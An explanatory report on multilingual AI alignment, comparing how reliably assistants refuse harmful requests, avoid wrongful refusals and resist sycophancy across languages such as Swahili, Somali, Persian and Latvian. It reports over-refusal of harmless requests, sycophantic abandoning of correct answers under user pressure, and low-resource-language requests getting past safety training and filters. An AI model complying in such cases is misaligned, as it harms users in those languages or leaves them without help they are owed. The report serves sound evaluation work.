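# Do speakers of different languages receive equally aligned AI assistance?

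## What does equally aligned assistance mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in many languages, but the companies that build them work mostly in English to make them safe, honest and helpful. Researchers call the aim of this work alignment, which is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend. An aligned model is helpful and honest, and declines to assist serious harm. A model has alignment parity if it is equally well aligned for speakers of every language it serves. "Equally" has several competing definitions, but two example requests can show what could be unequal.

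Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. In English, the assistant works out a dose from the child's weight, states the daily maximum and warns that some cold syrups contain the same drug. In Swahili, it might give the same answer, but it might also decline and tell the parent to see a doctor, get the dose wrong, or get the dose right and leave out the warning about syrups. The Swahili could be so stiff or brusque that the parent stops reading. If the parent writes back that a neighbour gives twice as much, the assistant might keep to its answer in English but accept the neighbour's dose in Swahili.

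Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb. An aligned assistant refuses in both languages. Another assistant could comply when asked in Swahili, or produce muddled text that neither refuses nor helps anyone build a bomb.

A refusal is any answer in which the model declines the request, either outright or by steering the user towards something safer. Refusing the bomb-maker is correct, but refusing the parent is a wrongful refusal, also called over-refusal. Giving way over the neighbour's dose is sycophancy, which *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) defines as agreeing with what a user believes even when the facts are against it. The wrong dose may instead come from a capability gap, a difference between languages in what the model knows or can do rather than in how it is disposed to behave.

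OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, led by speakers of Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The figure covers adults on individual plans, and OpenAI assigned each person the language they wrote the most messages in. Someone who writes English at work and Swahili at home therefore counts only toward the language they use more.

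### How developers make an assistant

Commercial developers publish little about their training, so the process is easiest to see in an open model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage of training a model that Swiss public institutions built and released together with its data.

In the first stage of training, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw text and learns to predict the next one, which gives it most of its knowledge and its grasp of each language. The first Apertus models read 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. That breadth is unusual, and even developers who want it are limited by what is on the web. W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys websites, found that 49.7% of them had content in English at the end of June, against 6.1% for Spanish, the second most common language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness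 Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a collection of over four billion web documents that developers use to train multilingual models. With English excluded, Russian had 605 million documents, while all African languages together made up less than 0.5% of the total. Developers also choose which languages to include. The multilingual portion of the training text for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) covers nineteen languages, including Danish and Finnish but not Swahili.

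A model trained only on raw text continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, instruction training (or supervised fine-tuning), developers show it example requests paired with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) describes the available datasets as "overwhelmingly English-centric". It adds 502,818 examples in English, Italian, French, Spanish and German, which do not directly help speakers of other languages, such as Swahili. Other developers use translation. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia built its multilingual examples from parallel sentences and from English examples in mathematics, code and science that another model had translated. Examples in those subjects teach a model to be useful in Japanese or Hindi, but they rarely call for a refusal.

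Preference training comes third. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Some developers, including the Apertus team, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Both approaches depend on comparisons in the target language, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes their unequal supply as a significant obstacle. The paper tests its method with as few as 100 comparisons in the target language.

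Reward models also judge answers more accurately in some languages than in others. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested them in 23 languages and found a significant difference between English and the rest. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared fifty leading reward models and found them more accurate and more consistent with each other in languages with plenty of data. In *mR3* (2025), reward models trained only on English came first on an English test but fell behind on multilingual ones, so the training language appears to account for part of this difference. A weak reward model can do lasting damage because training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well, even if, in Swahili for example, they score well partly by chance.

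Developers use "post-training" to mean all training after the initial training on raw text. For Apertus 1.5, this also includes a round of training on problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the behavior this report covers, from refusing to help a bomb-maker to correcting a mistaken parent, depends heavily on post-training.

Many companies place filters around the finished model. These are separate, usually smaller models that flag harmful requests or answers. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of such filters for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, had filters classify requests in ten African languages, including Swahili, as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1 or less out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Random guessing would have scored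 around 50, since about half the requests were safe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while others tended to flag harmless ones, so a Swahili speaker's experience could depend on which filter a company uses.

Safety research, like the data, leans toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main conferences on language technology. English-only safety papers outnumbered multilingual and non-English ones by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied. The review also looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published technical reports. Twenty offered wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports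 described safety training and testing in several languages. Developers may have done more than they reported. Still, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) seems right that the prevailing approach assumes safeguards built largely in English will carry over to other languages.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text to train on, and a low-resource language has little. Developers seldom publish their training mixtures, so researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a proxy. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) sets the cutoffs as follows.

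| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Hindi, Korean |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba |

The tiers measure how much text is available in a language, not how many people speak it. Dutch and Polish are in the top tier, while Hindi is not, despite having more speakers. A language in a low tier can still have many people using AI assistants. OpenAI lists Burmese among the three languages whose share of ChatGPT users has grown fastest since July 2023, in a ranking limited to languages with at least a million active users.

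Researchers disagree about whether Swahili is a low-resource language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) notes that studies that classify languages by their share of web-crawl data call it low-resource, while others call it mid-resource because so many people speak it and researchers have built a fair number of datasets for it. The paper's own audit of safety datasets places Swahili in the middle tier, above Hausa and below French, and Swahili fell between the two on most measures. Readers therefore have to check whether a result for "low-resource languages" includes Swahili.

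### Lack of ability or lack of alignment

Assistants are less capable in languages with less training data. In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues report models' scores on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across fourteen African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of similar age, showed nearly the same drop.

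Part of any difference in behaviour between languages will come from how well the model understands each one. If a model gets a paracetamol dose wrong in Swahili because it cannot follow the question, the developer needs more and better Swahili text. If it understands a question about how to build a bomb and answers it anyway, it needs safety training that works in Swahili. More Swahili text could make that problem worse by making the instructions clearer. The developer has to know which problem the model has in order to fix it, even though the distinction doesn't matter to a parent asking about a feverish child.

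Aziz and colleagues point out that a model may answer a harmful request either because it fails to recognise the harm or because it recognises the harm but does not act on it. The response looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial assistants.

A model can also seem well behaved because it lacks ability. In *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues found many cases of what they call incidental non-assistance, where a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. A test that checks only whether the user got help would count these as successes. To avoid that, they had a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) score safety and language quality separately, on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores below for African languages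 are averages across the ten languages in the study.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is nearly as safe in the African languages as in English, although it writes noticeably worse in them. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, writes them so poorly that its safety score is little evidence of what it is disposed to do. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model and may favor Luna, which is a reason not to make much of Luna's lead over its competitors. Such a bias would matter less when comparing one model's results across languages.

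In large commercial models, incomprehension may rarely be mistaken for safety. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of such models in ten languages, including Swahili. To the researchers' surprise, 22 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. To check whether the models had just failed to understand, the researchers had a second model sort the answers from xAI's Grok, the family they suspected, into genuine responses and incomprehension. Only 2.2% were incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the failure rate by less than one percentage point. The two studies are compatible, since I would not expect a small open model and a large commercial one to fail alike in Yoruba, but they mean that the same correction can't be applied to every model.

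Sycophancy has the same ambiguity, but a fairly simple method helps resolve it. Pokharel and Agrawal asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, first without pressure and then with the user objecting to its answer. A model that abandons a correct answer has given in, but one that abandons a wrong answer may not have known the answer in the first place. On one set of questions, in six languages, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about 65% of trials, and in nearly two thirds of those its first answer had been wrong. A single sycophancy rate would have combined the two cases. The method counts lucky guesses as knowledge, but it still gets closer to the cause than a count of changed answers does.

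### Four behaviours to compare

In 2023, researchers began to report that assistants refused harmful requests less reliably in languages other than English. Onuoha and colleagues describe one test in which a model from that period gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful Swahili requests from testers who were trying to defeat its safeguards. Developers have since replaced those models. In a 2026 repeat of the test, the simplest form of the failure had largely disappeared, but some other forms remained.

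Those early reports tested whether models refuse harmful requests. A model could pass every such test in Swahili and still serve Swahili speakers worse in three other respects: how fully and accurately it answers harmless questions, whether it resists pressure from a mistaken user, and what values it expresses on questions with no agreed answer.

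## Are harmful requests refused as reliably in every language?

The answer depends heavily on the assistant. The newest commercial models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests in the major languages their developers test. Small open models, which anyone can download and build into an app, often fail to refuse in languages with little training text. However, much of what they write instead is too garbled to be useful.

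### Current commercial models

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety and capability tests, with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, includes tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic sent the model single messages in 16 policy areas, such as illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence. Some were harmful requests, and others were harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It tested the model alone and as it runs on claude.ai, the company's chat product, where a system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation) includes safety instructions.

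Anthropic publishes the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely. Subtracting that from 100% gives the unsafe response rates below.

| Model | Unsafe responses, model alone | Unsafe responses, claude.ai | Wrongful refusals, model alone | Wrongful refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
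| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Each figure pools all seven languages, which could hide a large gap. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, Fable 5.1 on its own could have failed on 37% of requests in one language and on none in the other six. A low pooled rate leaves less room for such a gap. With the same equal split, the unsafe response rate on claude.ai could not have passed 3.3% in any language. The model alone wrongly refused 0% of harmless requests overall, so it must have refused almost none in each language. On claude.ai, it also responded safely to every single-message request about suicide and self-harm, so that result holds in each language tested.

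Extreme differences between languages are unlikely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. The subject of the request mattered far more. Mythos Preview gave unsafe responses to about 2% of harmful requests overall but to more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs. Drug requests also account for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

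None of the seven is a low-resource language, so these results may not hold for Swahili or Burmese. The best evidence on current commercial models in such languages comes from outside the companies. In *AfriGuard*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were only slightly less safe in African languages than in English.

### Filters can widen the gap

A commercial assistant usually combines a model with filters, but Anthropic ran the tests above without its production filters. Filters can also determine who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

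A harmful request succeeds only if the model answers it and the filter misses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 5% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili, and that a filter misses 10% of harmful requests in English and 50% in Swahili. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of harmful requests succeed in English and 10% in Swahili. The fourfold gap in the model and the fivefold gap in the filter multiply into a twentyfold gap overall. In practice, the model and the filter may well miss the same requests, such as those in unusual dialects, in which case the filter protects less than this calculation suggests. For harmless requests, the errors add up instead, because either the model or the filter can block the request.

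*The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) compared five filters on requests from four collections covering 18 languages. The filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian. All five caught harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others. Granite Guardian did best, but its smaller version caught some harmful requests in English and passed the same requests as safe in up to five of nine other languages. The developers appear to have trained all five only on English requests labelled safe or unsafe. If so, how well a filter detects harm in Korean or Bengali would depend on how well its underlying model connects those languages to English. Vajjala suggests that Granite Guardian's underlying model does this better.

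Vajjala then tested the two Granite filters in ten languages on a collection that includes harmless text. Both filters flagged too much of the harmless text. They were more accurate on harmful text than on harmless text, and the gap was widest in relatively low-resource languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi. A high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a filter can catch most harmful Swahili requests simply by flagging most Swahili requests. Swahili speakers would then have ordinary questions blocked too.

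Vajjala found that the collections label some ambiguous and even innocent questions as harmful, so a filter that sensibly let them through was marked wrong. These labels probably distort the overall scores more than the comparison between languages, at least where a collection contains the same requests in translation. A bigger limitation is that four of the five filters were small enough to run on a laptop. Large companies may use better ones, but outsiders can seldom test those separately.

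### Four chatbots in Persian

In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four chatbot products in English and Persian: ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini (Gemini 3 Fast), Claude (Claude Opus 4.6) and Grok (Grok 4.1). For its report *Lost in Translation*, the ADL asked each one eight questions about antisemitism and the war between the United States and Iran, ten times in each language. The ADL reports 800 responses, although that design would produce 640.

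Most of ADL's questions were loaded, and it wanted the chatbots to answer them and reject the prejudice they contained, not to refuse. All four did this more clearly in English. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini nearly always agreed in English but rarely did in Persian. Grok flatly rejected a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of Donald Trump in English, but in Persian it said only that the theory was not true in the strictest sense. ADL quotes examples and describes patterns without counting them, so its study has no failure rate to compare with those of other tests.

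ADL distinguishes this softness from gaps in knowledge. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers none. Several of the chatbots' Persian answers discussed the war as something that might happen, weeks after it had begun. ADL could not tell why, but the chatbots may have searched the web more readily when the question was in English. If so, part of the gap comes from how the companies set up web search, and safety training in Persian would not fix that part.

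The evidence on tone is weaker than the evidence on links and dates. ADL's researchers read the Persian answers mostly in machine translation, which can blunt a firm statement, and a native speaker checked only a small sample. They also applied what ADL calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. One question used an insult so common in Persian that Persian texts seldom remark on it, and a model trained on those texts would tend not to either. ADL replies that a model that can identify the insult as antisemitic in English has the information it needs to do so in Persian. That seems right, but people could still disagree about how often an assistant should comment on a user's vocabulary, whereas whether a war has started is a question of fact.

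### Somali and West African languages

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. The requests came from two well-known English collections and covered seven categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear responses, meaning those that were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. It declined to grade 34 of the 800 answers, which Dahir labelled by hand.

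Because there were 100 requests in each language, the counts below are also percentages. No English response was unclear.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B (Cohere) | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

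Refusals fell by between 40 and 93 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. They fell in every category of harm, by an average of 80 points for privacy and 53 for misinformation, though each category had only 10 to 20 requests. But most of the requests that were no longer refused got unclear responses instead. Aya complied with more harmful requests in English than in Somali, and Qwen complied with the same number in both.

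Of the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance, Dahir found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Gemma also refused far more Somali requests than any other model. It seems to know enough Somali to recognise many harmful requests and to answer others fluently. It answered no harmful requests in English. Nine answers from one model are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the worry that a model can become more dangerous in a language as it learns to write it.

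Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests to see whether they could hold a conversation. Gemma stayed on topic in 62% of its answers, Aya in 22%, Llama in 6% and Qwen in none. A model that can't answer ordinary questions is unlikely to refuse dangerous ones clearly. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali appear to have little to do with whether a request is harmful.

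Several features of the test may have widened the gap. Developers may have trained their models on those well-known English requests but not on the Somali versions, which were new. That would raise the English refusal rate. Three of the four models ran in a compressed form that may damage Somali more than English. The system prompt, which told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, was always in English, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. These features probably don't explain Llama's fall from 100 refusals to seven, but the size of such a fall doesn't measure the amount of extra harm.

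Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. These numbers deserve little weight. The test had only 14 requests per language, so a single answer moves the rate by seven points. The requests in the African languages were also worded quite differently from the English ones, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of language from that of wording.

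The grading is a more serious problem. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain English phrases or was very short. If Gemini declined in 20 or more words of Hausa, the program would have recorded that it complied. This error alone could produce much of the reported gap. *AfriGuard*, which used a judge model rather than a list of phrases, found a much smaller difference for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash may really have been less safe in West African languages, but establishing that would take a better test.

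### European languages

Most European Union languages have far more digital text than Somali or Igala, but small models still have trouble with some of them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, introduces RefusEU, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 12 European languages. Its test set has 1,400 questions per language, 100 for each of 14 categories of harm. The researchers had models write the questions directly in each language instead of translating one English list. The table gives the unsafe response rates of two models from the same family, one with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and one with about 70 billion.

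| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 3.29% |
| German | 0.65% | 0.36% |
| French | 1.55% | 0.93% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 3.29% |
| Italian | 2.85% | 2.29% |
| Spanish | 2.90% | 1.00% |
| Portuguese | 3.55% | 1.79% |
| Slovak | 12.15% | 2.43% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.79% |
| Lithuanian | 15.40% | 4.93% |
| Slovenian | 33.65% | 7.43% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 5.64% |

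The small model gave unsafe answers to about a third of the harmful questions in Slovenian and Latvian, but to fewer than one in a hundred in English and German. The large model's highest rate of unsafe answers was 7.43%. It was also less safe in English than in French or Czech. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that some commercial configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

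Krasnodębska and colleagues classify Polish as a low-resource language, but the small model was safer in Polish than in Italian or Spanish. This is less surprising given that Polish has a large share of web text. The high rates are in languages with fewer speakers and less text, and they vary a lot within that group. Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related and have similar numbers of speakers, yet the small model's rate was more than twice as high in Latvian as in Lithuanian.

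Two safety filters graded the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. Since filters work unevenly across languages, a grader that flags too much Latvian could have inflated the Latvian rates. The questions may also have been harder to refuse in some languages. But both models were given the same questions and graders, so neither problem readily explains why the Latvian rate was 34.55% for the smaller model and 5.64% for the larger one.

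### Size, openness and age

RefusEU provides the cleanest evidence on model size because the two Llama models it tests come from the same generation and developer. The average unsafe response rate was higher in the six languages the study classed as low-resource than in the six it classed as high-resource, by 16.5 percentage points for the small model and 2.8 for the large one. A larger model is usually more proficient in each language, which could help it recognise a harmful request in Slovenian and refuse it clearly.

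In the available tests, open models have larger safety gaps between languages than closed ones, but the open models are also generally smaller. In *AfriGuard*, Google's open Gemma 4 31B and closed Gemini 3.6 Flash were about equally safe in English, but in African languages Gemma's safety score fell by 19 points and Gemini's by five. Google does not disclose Gemini's size, so the difference could come from scale, from more training text in African languages or from more safety training in them. Publishing a model's weights does not change what the model writes, but it lets other companies run the model without filters or a system prompt. Users of a cheap local app may therefore get the model without these protections in the languages where it is least safe.

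Newer models are probably safer across languages, though few studies isolate the effect of age. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe a 2024 study of the EU's 24 official languages in which attempts to bypass the safeguards of two large models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, succeeded more often in languages with fewer resources. When the early Swahili test was repeated in 2026, the simplest failures had largely gone. The leading models' size and safety training have both changed since 2023, and these tests can't separate the two effects. All four models in SomaliBench date from 2024, so its results may be out of date even for small models. Gemma 4 is much newer, and its large drop in African languages suggests that the problem did not end with the 2024 models.

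None of these studies measures refusal rates by language in a finished commercial product with its filters running. Anthropic tested without its production filters, Vajjala tested filters on their own, and ADL tested finished products but did not count refusals. A company could run this test fairly easily, since it has both the filters and the requests.

The comparisons between languages also use single questions, while people often have long conversations with an assistant. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded safely to 99.3% of single messages involving a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations on the subject. The system prompt on claude.ai raised the 60% to 94%. If safeguards weaken over a long conversation in English, they could weaken faster in Somali, and tests that use single questions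 would not detect this.

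## How far can comparisons between languages be trusted?

Large gaps between languages are probably real. Flawed questions or grading could hardly explain why Llama 3.1 8B was so much less safe in Latvian than in English, but they could easily produce a gap of five percentage points.

Suppose a grader marks a model's responses as unsafe for 4% of a set of requests in English and 10% in Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili, or Swahili may be harder for every model. A few of the requests may be unusually hard to recognise as harmful in Swahili. The translator may have changed the meaning of some requests, or the grader may have misread some answers. The 10% rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and more safety training would help in only some of these cases.

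### Splitting the rate into its parts

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of a student. Here the student is a model, the question is a harmful request and the right answer is a safe response. The requests came from MultiJail, which has 315 requests in English and translations into nine other languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 graded them.

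The formula for the chance of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the model is overall |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β (beta) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
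| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language makes requests in general, for all models |
| τ (tau) | How much harder this request is in this language than β and γ predict |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

A hypothetical model has θ = 2 and δ = 0, and a hypothetical request has α = 1 and β = 0.5. In English the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of a safe response. If γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8 in Swahili, the sum falls to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. The model itself is no less safe, because θ and δ have not changed. Most of the drop comes from this one request (τ), and a little from Swahili in general (γ). If α were 2, the chances would be 95% in English and 73% in Swahili.

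The formula has no term for translation or grading. A single mistranslated request would show up in that request's τ. But if the Swahili translations were poor throughout, or the grader were harsher on Swahili, the effect would show up in γ and look like a property of the language. The researchers therefore had to check translation and grading separately.

The data alone also can't determine how much of a difference comes from γ and how much from τ. Adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from every Swahili τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. To separate the two, the researchers picked 40 requests that seemed about equally hard in every language and held their τ close to zero. In simulations, this selection method worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier, but it did worse than random selection when translation made half of all requests harder and none easier.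 With a mixture like the one in the real data, it comfortably beat random selection.

The fitted formula predicts responses well. The researchers held back a fifth of the data and compared safe responses in it with unsafe ones. The formula gave the safe response the higher probability of being safe about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple average of how models had handled each request in each language. The formula's figure was still 87.5% when an entire language was missing from the data. When an entire company's models were missing, the simple average did slightly better than the formula.

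After allowing for each language's overall difference from English, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were still harder than in English, compared with between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. These percentages exclude the 40 fixed requests. The largest values of τ were mostly for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, and less often for abstract ones, such as discrimination.

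### Models that are less safe in English

OpenAI's models often had their highest unsafe response rates in Swahili or Javanese, as Zhang and colleagues had expected from earlier research. But English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so these are fewer than 22 independent cases. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models, most of them Grok.

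The gap was widest for Grok models that answer without reasoning first. They gave unsafe responses 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions were safer, at 10.0% and 6.8%. After the researchers corrected for misunderstood requests, Grok's unsafe response rate was still six to ten points higher in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. Using English as the baseline also made little difference. With each of the other nine languages as the baseline, 19 to 22 configurations were least safe in English.

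A more serious objection is that MultiJail's requests were English to begin with. Slang that makes a request pointed in English can fall flat in translation and leave a model with less to comply with. Zhang and colleagues offer three replies:

- If translation made requests strange to the models, they should be less safe in other languages, and these models were safer.
- Every model received the same requests, yet the companies' models differed in which languages were least safe.
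- The pattern appeared again in XSafety, a collection that other researchers built in a different way.

The first reply doesn't address the worry, which is that translation makes requests weaker and so would make models look safer. The second is much better, because a flaw in the requests can't by itself explain why Grok did worst in English and OpenAI's models did not. The flaw could still exaggerate that difference, since a model that already refuses nearly everything in English can't look much safer in other languages.

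The third reply may be stronger than Zhang and colleagues realised. They describe XSafety's requests as English in origin, but *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the collection, reports that 13 of its 14 categories come from an earlier set. XSafety's builders had to remove sentences tied to Chinese culture from that set, so many of the requests were probably first written in Chinese, which would have given English no special advantage. Zhang and colleagues also mention only Google Translate, while *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading.

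On XSafety, the number of configurations that were least safe in English was again 22, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group and eight from OpenAI joined it. Some models seem to be less safe in English, but which ones depends on the test.

Other results support the same conclusion, including RefusEU's for Llama 3.1 70B, which did not depend on translated questions. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores, where 1 is perfect, on English requests alone and on the full set in four languages. Two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the full set, while the newer Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both. Because English makes up a quarter of the full set, this comparison understates any gap between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three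 languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both.

### Errors in translated tests

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail, a collection its creators had described as natively translated. Of the 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems, or 11% in total.

Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Most of the translations were good, so the bad ones had little effect on the overall pattern, but they had a large effect on individual requests. Among the 50 most extreme values of τ, the researchers found six severe mistranslations. One, in Bengali, turned a question about stealing a car into a question about warming a car up. GPT-5.2 graded only 43% of the responses to it as safe, though many of the rest may have been harmless advice about engines.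 Different translations of that question account for seven of the 15 largest values of τ. In a test with a few hundred requests, a handful of errors like this could shift a language's score by a point or more.

An accurate translation can still change how a request comes across. The native speakers examined 30 requests that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as Social Security numbers. Others sounded less threatening or more formal in the target language. The sample is too small to establish how common the problem is.

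Some requests were not clearly harmful, even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from a person who wanted to stop criminals using their credit card. The grading scale ran from full compliance to clear refusal and gave no credit for helping when help was appropriate. A model that refused everything would therefore have scored perfectly, and models would have looked safer in languages where they refused more often out of excessive caution.

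### Translated or natively written questions?

Questions written directly in each language avoid translation errors and can cover harms that English tests leave out. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated test keeps its English source's assumptions about what is harmful. A translated American test, for example, is unlikely to include a scam that depends on Kenya's mobile payment system. *XL-SafetyBench* defines 25 types of harm for each country based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

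Translated tests may also make models look more cautious than local users would find them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compared requests from a standard English collection with requests from a community source, both in English and in Twi, a Ghanaian language. Models tended to be more lenient or less consistent with culturally familiar requests.

Few safety tests rely wholly on native text or wholly on translation. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety tests and ten capability tests. Of these 37, eight used only native text, two only translations from English, two only machine-generated text, and 25 a mixture. Low-resource languages were the main focus of nine capability tests but only seven safety tests. Researchers evidently know how to collect native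 text in these languages but have done so less often for safety tests.

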